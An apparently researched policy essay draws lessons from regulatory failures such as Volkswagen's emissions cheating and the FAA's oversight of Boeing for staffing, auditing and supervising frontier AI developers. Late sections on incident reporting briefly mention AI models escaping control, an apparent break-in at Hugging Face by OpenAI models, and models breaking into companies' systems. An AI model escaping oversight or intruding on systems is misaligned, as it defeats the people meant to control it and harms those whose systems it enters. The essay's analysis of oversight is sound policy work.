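The EPA gave three reasons for not catching Volkswagen sooner, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018). Diesel cars were a tiny share of the market and did not seem to need special attention. Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, though the law required it to. The EPA also relied on standard laboratory tests that could not detect the software.

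None of these is just a staff shortage, although an agency with more people might have paid attention to a smaller market. The main weakness was the testing method. Dan Carder, who led the university's research centre, compared the official tests to giving students the exam questions in advance.

The EPA had good reason to expect cheating. It had taken action against Volkswagen in 1974 over undisclosed devices that altered emission controls. In the late 1990s, regulators found that six truck engine makers had used software that made their engines perform differently in tests than on the road. The makers called it a misunderstanding, but the settlement cost them $1 billion. The settlement also led to the development of portable testing equipment, on which the university team's instruments were later based.

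After the scandal, the EPA began to vary its laboratory tests and to measure some cars on the road. Its inspector general found that the new methods had caught violations by other manufacturers.

European authorities had even more warning. They had known for over a decade that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, but none of them looked for cheating, according to L24's *Car emissions*. The article summarises the findings of a committee that the European Parliament set up in December 2015. The Parliament's own summary, *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017), also notes large differences between laboratory and road results.

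The scandal did not make these authorities much stricter. According to Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's work, national investigations found that most diesel models seemed to use some strategy to evade the limits. But when the committee finished in 2017, governments had ordered no recalls and withdrawn no approvals, though manufacturers had recalled some cars voluntarily under public and political pressure. The committee concluded that the authorities' inaction broke EU law.

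### Telling the explanations apart

Since the possible causes can look alike from outside, the following evidence could help to tell them apart:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Shortage of capacity | Cases wait for someone to take them up, and results improve as staff numbers rise |
| Capture by industry | Managers side with a company against their own experts, or treat it more gently than similar companies |
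| Lack of political will | The public body does nothing when someone hands it the evidence |
| Weak law | A full investigation finds harm but no breach of the rules |
| Penalties too small | A company pays for one violation and then commits another |

A lack of capacity poorly explains NHTSA's shortfall, because its investigating teams grew by more than half without opening more cases. For the FAA, the best evidence would come from comparing systems within one aircraft. Suppose its engineers checked 100 systems themselves and left 100 equally difficult ones to Boeing. If serious faults later appeared in two of the systems the FAA checked and ten of those it delegated, more FAA engineers would probably have made the plane safer. If the numbers were about equal, the rules or the test methods would be a more likely cause of the faults than a shortage of engineers.

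Adding people may also fail if they are not independent. Stein and colleagues cite research that links good audits to independence, resources, competence and access. Boeing had plenty of representatives, who knew the product and worked inside the company, so their clearest shortfall was independence.

The evidence of capture is stronger for the FAA than for any body in the nine cases. The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel noted that the FAA did not seem to let many other companies approve their own certification plans, though the panel had not examined them all. That suggests special treatment, but a short-staffed office also has the most reason to delegate to its largest applicant. Capture is a weaker explanation for the FAA's approval of MCAS, because the officials who let Boeing remove it from the manual did not know about the redesign. To show that capture caused the approval,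 investigators would need to find a manager who knew of the danger and ignored it.

Critics suspected regulatory capture in the Street View case mainly because an official moved to Google, and in the Wirecard case mainly because the company was seen as a national champion. A better test would be whether each regulator treated similar companies without such ties or status differently.

Political will is easier to test, because outsiders sometimes investigate for free. Once journalists or researchers have supplied the evidence, a regulator can no longer say it did nothing because it lacked investigators. European governments had such evidence about diesel cars and still failed to act. New York's consumer department did little better when it declined to look into every possible violation that the state's auditors had found. A regulator may still need lawyers to defend its decision in court,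 so the test works best for steps that take few resources, such as writing to a company to ask for an explanation.

Weak law contributed to the 737 MAX disaster. Boeing certified the plane as a new version of a 1967 design, so the rules required a new assessment only of the changed parts and whatever the changes affected. The international panel found that the FAA had followed this procedure, but that the procedure did not adequately address how changes could combine. The FAA also let Boeing omit a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, accepting that installing one would be impractical and expensive. That decision could be a sign of regulatory capture, or a fair use of a rule that allowed exceptions.

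A shortage of experts can itself weaken the law, because agencies need experts to keep the rules up to date. The panel found that some of the FAA's regulations and guidance were out of date, and NHTSA has been slow to write the rules Congress ordered. More staff would help in such cases, but only after new rules took effect.

Small penalties might explain why some companies offend again. Volkswagen settled the 1974 case for $120,000, and in 2005 it paid $1.1 million for failing to report and fix a faulty part promptly, according to Carder and colleagues. Suppose a company saves $50 million by breaking a rule and has a one in ten chance of being caught and fined $1 million. The expected fine is $100,000. Doubling the number of inspectors might double the chance of detection, but that would raise the expected fine to only $200,000, far less than the company saves.

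Large fines do not always deter companies either. Volkswagen decided to cheat after the truck-engine makers had already paid their $1 billion. Its own inquiry dated the decision to more than ten years before 2015. The US penalties for Volkswagen later came to $4.3 billion. The company may have thought it was unlikely to get caught, since regulators still tested diesel cars only in the laboratory.

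## What the cases suggest for overseeing frontier AI

Only a few companies develop frontier AI models, so a regulator should find them easier to oversee than New York's thousands of employers or the 548 listed companies whose accounts a German panel checked. A regulator with 96 specialists overseeing six companies could assign 16 to each. They would have time to learn how the company builds and tests its models, and would not have to wait for complaints to decide where to look.

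Dealing with so few companies also has drawbacks. A regulator that loses one company's cooperation can no longer examine much of the industry. Britain's AI Security Institute faced this problem in September 2026, when the White House asked two companies to withhold their models. A large company can also have far more people working on an audit than its regulator does, as Boeing did.

### Speed, pay and secrecy

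AI changes faster than cars or aircraft. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-related tasks. At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year and 32-fold in 18 months.

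A model that can do longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous. But if a regulator takes 18 months to agree on a test, every new model may pass it by the time the test takes effect. A law on frontier AI therefore needs to let the regulator change its tests without new legislation.

The people who could write such tests are expensive to hire. The average salaries Stein and colleagues collected in 2024 were as high as $182,000 for a deep-learning engineer, compared with $122,000 for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst. Leading researchers at the AI companies can earn far more than either.

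Secrecy is a greater problem too. A model's weights are among its developer's most valuable assets, so the company has good reason to limit who sees them. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because leaked questions could end up in a model's training data and make the next result meaningless.

AI may help auditors as well as the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures where possible and suggest that AI could summarise documents too sensitive for a company to share directly. A small regulator could also use a model to search more files than its staff have time to read.

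The regulator would still have to check the model's work, especially if the audited company had built the model. Suppose staff read 300 randomly chosen files that the model had marked as irrelevant, and all 300 really were irrelevant. They could be fairly confident that the model was wrong about less than 1% of the files it had marked that way. But if it had marked a million files as irrelevant, that could still mean almost 10,000 mistakes.

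### Where the estimate of hundreds of staff comes from

Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the US needs hundreds of people to audit advanced AI, based mainly on the size of other regulators. For each industry, they divided the number of public staff who do auditing work by the industry's yearly revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the American generative AI industry in 2024.

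The aviation estimate starts with the 5,140 people in the FAA's Flight Standards branch. It assumes that they were split evenly across the branch's three areas of responsibility, so that a third, or 1,713, worked on the relevant one. Subtracting a fifth of these for enforcement work leaves 1,370. The estimate then adds 452 people for two of the aircraft certification branch's six tasks, again assuming an even split.

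That made 1,822 auditing staff. With revenue of $63 billion from commercial aircraft, the FAA had 28.92 auditing staff for every billion dollars, and 25 times that is 723. The same method gives very different results for other industries:

| Industry | Auditing staff | US revenue ($ billion) | Staff per $ billion | Staff for a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | 0.36 | 66.67 | 1,667 |
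| Aviation | 1,822 | 63 | 28.92 | 723 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 0.81 | 13.58 | 340 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 184.61 | 6.54 | 163 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 160.8 | 0.19 | 5 |

The paper rounds the staff numbers to 40 for nuclear cybersecurity, 1,800 for aviation and 1,200 for medical devices, and gives the results as ranges, such as 600–900 for aviation. It concludes that AI needs hundreds of auditors if it is as risky as the industries that governments watch most closely.

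The nuclear figure is the least reliable. Dividing 36 by 0.36 gives 100, not 66.67, and correcting this would raise the result to 2,500. But only 12 of the 36 people worked on cybersecurity, while the others dealt with employees' fitness for duty and mock attacks on power stations. Counting only those 12 would lower the corrected result to about 830. The revenue figure is also the industry's spending on cybersecurity, whereas the aviation row uses sales of the product itself.

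The aviation figure has a similar problem. Most of the FAA staff it counts work in Flight Standards, which oversees airlines, pilots and mechanics, but the revenue seems to come only from aircraft. Counting only the 452 people in aircraft certification, whose work is closest to testing an AI model, gives a figure of about 180.

A more basic weakness is that the method counts the staff regulators have rather than the staff they need. The FAA had 1,800 auditing staff but only 24 engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing. The count also leaves out people who develop audit methods, though developing them is a large part of the work in a field with few established tests.

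Stein and colleagues call their figures rough approximations and acknowledge that demand for audits may not follow the industry's revenue. Growth since 2024 makes this problem more obvious. If the American industry now earned $100 billion a year, the aviation rate would give about 2,900 people and the medical-device rate about 650. But a company that sells the same model to four times as many customers does not need four times as many tests. Staffing needs depend more on the number of new models and how thoroughly a regulator wants to test each one.

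The paper's second estimate is based on the work needed to audit one model, rather than on revenue. Eleven people who worked at AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profit organisations thought that each of the four most demanding kinds of test might soon need 10 to 100 people for a month. Together, the four would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. Running them on ten new models a year would therefore take about 33 to 333 people working full time.

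A regulator that ran the hardest tests itself would probably need at least 100 people and perhaps several hundred. Two weak methods roughly agree on this estimate, so it is better supported than it would be by either method alone, but it is too imprecise to determine whether a government should pay for 200 people or 800.

### Testing by public bodies

A government can reduce the number by doing only some of the testing itself. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, run tests that look inside a model or involve national-security secrets. Private firms could do simpler black-box tests and check how companies manage risk.

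Britain's institute has the best record of direct testing, but companies can stop giving it models. A bill from U.S. Senator Mark Warner would make government access mandatory for American developers. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. A company that refused would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

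Twenty-one days is short, because thorough testing could take the whole period and leave the company no time to fix what the testers find. The minimum fine, $36.5 million a year, is also small for the largest developers. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue earns that much in less than a day and a half.

A 2025 bill would have the Energy Department test frontier AI models and would set fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would try to break through the models' safeguards and, where possible, also arrange independent assessments.

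Even if testing were compulsory, a government could still stop its own testers from publishing. The American centre still had its staff and its agreements with companies in June 2026, when officials told it to stop publishing. A law that makes companies hand over models should therefore also require the testers to publish at least their main findings, so that the public does not have to trust the government as well as the company.

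### Private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing, partly so that the system does not depend entirely on governments' technical skill. A public-interest body would audit these organisations. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The new body would write standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

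Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these could gain business from the plan. But the paper addresses the main objection, that an auditor may be lenient with a company that pays it, as critics suspected PwC was with Facebook. It proposes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

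Waiting periods waste expertise in a field that changes this fast. If METR's trend continued, models could do tasks about 100 times as long by the time an engineer had waited two years to join an auditor. A shorter period, combined with a ban on auditing one's former employer, would waste less expertise.

Two American bills would put a version of this plan into law. The first is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a draft in June 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department's testing centre to license "independent verification organizations". Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire one, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

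The draft authorises $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to approve the money each year. If all of it went to specialists at $250,000 each, it would pay for 400 people, which is at least close to Stein and colleagues' estimate.

The centre would have to do more than oversee private auditors. The draft gives it 27 duties, including research on labelling AI-generated content and a list of jobs for which people need AI training. The section that creates the centre would expire three years after becoming law, which would make it hard to recruit anyone who wants a lasting career there.

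Another clause bars any government from regulating a company's activities using information that the company gives the centre. Read literally, this might stop officials from acting on an audit report, even though the draft also requires the centre to refer problems to the attorney general.

In June, a House committee unanimously approved a separate bill that would authorise only $20 million a year for the centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment, which he then withdrew. He conceded that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed.

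In July Obernolte turned the oversight part of the draft into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its original co-sponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of the licensing. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

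A licensed auditor hired by such a developer can demand unredacted documents and access to systems and staff. At least every six months, the auditor must report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the auditor has seven days after that to judge whether the plan is adequate. The under secretary can order an extra audit at any time.

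Several of these rules would have helped the FTC, which received one of PwC's answers only through Facebook. The bill would also require the auditor to describe any serious limit on its access, so the government could see what the auditor had not examined.

The developer would still choose and pay the auditor. The bill would also protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over the disasters they are supposed to help prevent. This protection may persuade firms to enter a risky new market, but it removes one reason to audit carefully. In place of lawsuits, the bill relies mainly on the threat that an auditor could lose its licence if a model it approved proves inadequately protected. For this threat to work, the government needs enough skilled people to spot a bad audit before a disaster happens.

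### Supervision on the banking model

Bank supervisors read a bank's internal risk assessments, interview its employees and examine new products before launch, even when they don't suspect a violation. They can also require changes. Wills proposes the same approach for AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

A law would forbid companies to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. At first, supervisors would mainly collect regular reports on development and safety tests, and share good practices between companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a company's licence. Wills argues that this approach lets a government build expertise before it commits to detailed rules.

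This approach is well suited to catching some of the earlier kinds of failure. A supervisor with regular access to Facebook might have learned that the company treated developers who broke its rules differently depending on how much money those developers brought in. Supervisors could also see models that a company uses internally but has not announced, which tests before release would miss.

Supervision has a mixed record, however. It did not prevent the 2008 banking crisis. In Germany, BaFin directly supervised Wirecard Bank while the fraud went on in other parts of the group. A law on AI would therefore need to cover a developer's whole corporate group.

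Wills lists several objections, including arbitrary decisions and the danger that hackers would target supervisors to steal companies' secrets. Capture seems the most serious, because supervisors would spend years working closely with a few companies, any of which could offer them a much better-paid job.

Capture would also be hard to notice. If supervisors privately persuade a company to fix a fault, outsiders cannot tell whether the supervisors were effective or too lenient. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has this problem with its hundreds of advisory contacts a year. Supervisory agencies could publish their reasons for major decisions and assign staff to different companies every few years, although they would lose some knowledge of a company with each reassignment.

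### Fees, pay and borrowed experts

A regulator can fund itself by charging the industry it oversees. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has collected fees from companies seeking review of new drugs. The money let it hire more reviewers, and decisions became faster. But the agency agrees to target review times in return, and Congress has to renew the fees every five years. This gives a regulator a reason to avoid delays that annoy the companies, even justified ones.

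The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would let the centre charge large developers and licensed auditors up to the cost of its work. If six developers split annual fees of $100 million equally, each would pay about $17 million. The fees would depend on the centre's costs, not on profits, so a developer that was losing money would still pay, unlike a loss-making platform under the EU's Digital Services Act. The centre could spend the money without waiting for Congress, which would protect it from some budget cuts but not from an order to stop publishing.

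Fees alone do not solve the problem of government pay scales. The draft would let the commerce secretary hire technical experts outside the usual rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. It would also remove the 15-person limit on specialists that NIST, the centre's parent agency, can hire under a similar power. In the House committee, Obernolte proposed lifting a cap on such experts in the smaller bill but withdrew that amendment too, Roll Call reported.

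Higher pay would attract more candidates, though the companies could still outbid the government. Britain's institute has recruited more than 100 specialists while paying less than companies do, apparently because the work is interesting. A government that offers good pay but no access to new models, or no prospect of publishing the results, might do worse. Specialists also need some protection from sudden cuts. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, lost several of its newest experts on automated vehicles in 2025.

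Secondments can fill a gap in expertise quickly. NASA's engineers gave NHTSA an answer about Toyota within ten months, but nobody at NHTSA could reassess their work when new evidence appeared. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts whom a public body can call on at short notice. The pool would work better if each expert worked alongside a permanent employee who stayed on the case. Experts on loan from an AI company would also have to stay out of audits of that company and its competitors.

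### Access, incident reports and whistleblowers

A right of access would have helped in more of the nine cases than any other single remedy. How far such a right extends depends heavily on its wording. For example, the FRONTIER Act requires a yearly audit of every developer that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The company may require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copy documents. These limits protect trade secrets but make it hard for a second expert to check the auditor's conclusions.

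Incident reports are easier to arrange. But as with NHTSA's order on crash reports, companies that monitor their products closely will have more to report. This could give AI developers a perverse incentive not to search their test records for escaped models.

The two congressional bills define reportable incidents more broadly than California's SB 53. Both include "loss of control" of a frontier model, which would probably cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models. The June draft allows 15 days for a report, while July's FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours from the time a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. The FRONTIER Act also requires a quarterly summary of the risks from models a company uses internally, unless the government agrees to another schedule.

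A three-day reporting deadline is better if other companies need a warning, but early reports will often be wrong or incomplete, so a regulator needs staff to follow them up. Under both bills, officials must review every report from a developer but can ignore reports from the public, including any from a company whose systems an AI model has broken into.

Employees may know about problems that their company has not disclosed, as some at Boeing knew about the alarming simulator test. The June draft protects AI whistleblowers against retaliation, which might encourage them to speak. That protection is useful only if someone listens to them, and the German panel left a willing whistleblower out of its first examination of Wirecard, although talking to one would have taken almost no effort.

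### Who enforces the state laws

Two American states already have laws on frontier AI. In California, the state's emergency services office receives reports of safety incidents under SB 53. The attorney general can enforce the law by seeking penalties in court, but companies do not need state approval before they release a model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's bank and insurance regulator, runs the register and will oversee incident reports, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Its colleagues in the department know how to supervise companies, but not necessarily how to test AI. The office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, according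 to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

The attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate enforcement unit, ASSET, in November. It will enforce the state's AI laws, investigate possible harms and help develop policy (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). The unit also deals with digital scams and privacy, and from June 2027 it will enforce new protections for children who use chatbots (*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*, 2026). Complaints about scams and children's chatbots will probably far outnumber reports about frontier models, so the unit may have to reserve some staff for the RAISE Act. New York City's consumer department faced a similar choice and gave its hiring law little attention.

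Congress might also override state laws before the states' offices have much experience. The June draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers under the federal rules. New York's new lawyers could therefore remain useful even if the state's law no longer applied, particularly if a future federal administration preferred not to enforce the rules.
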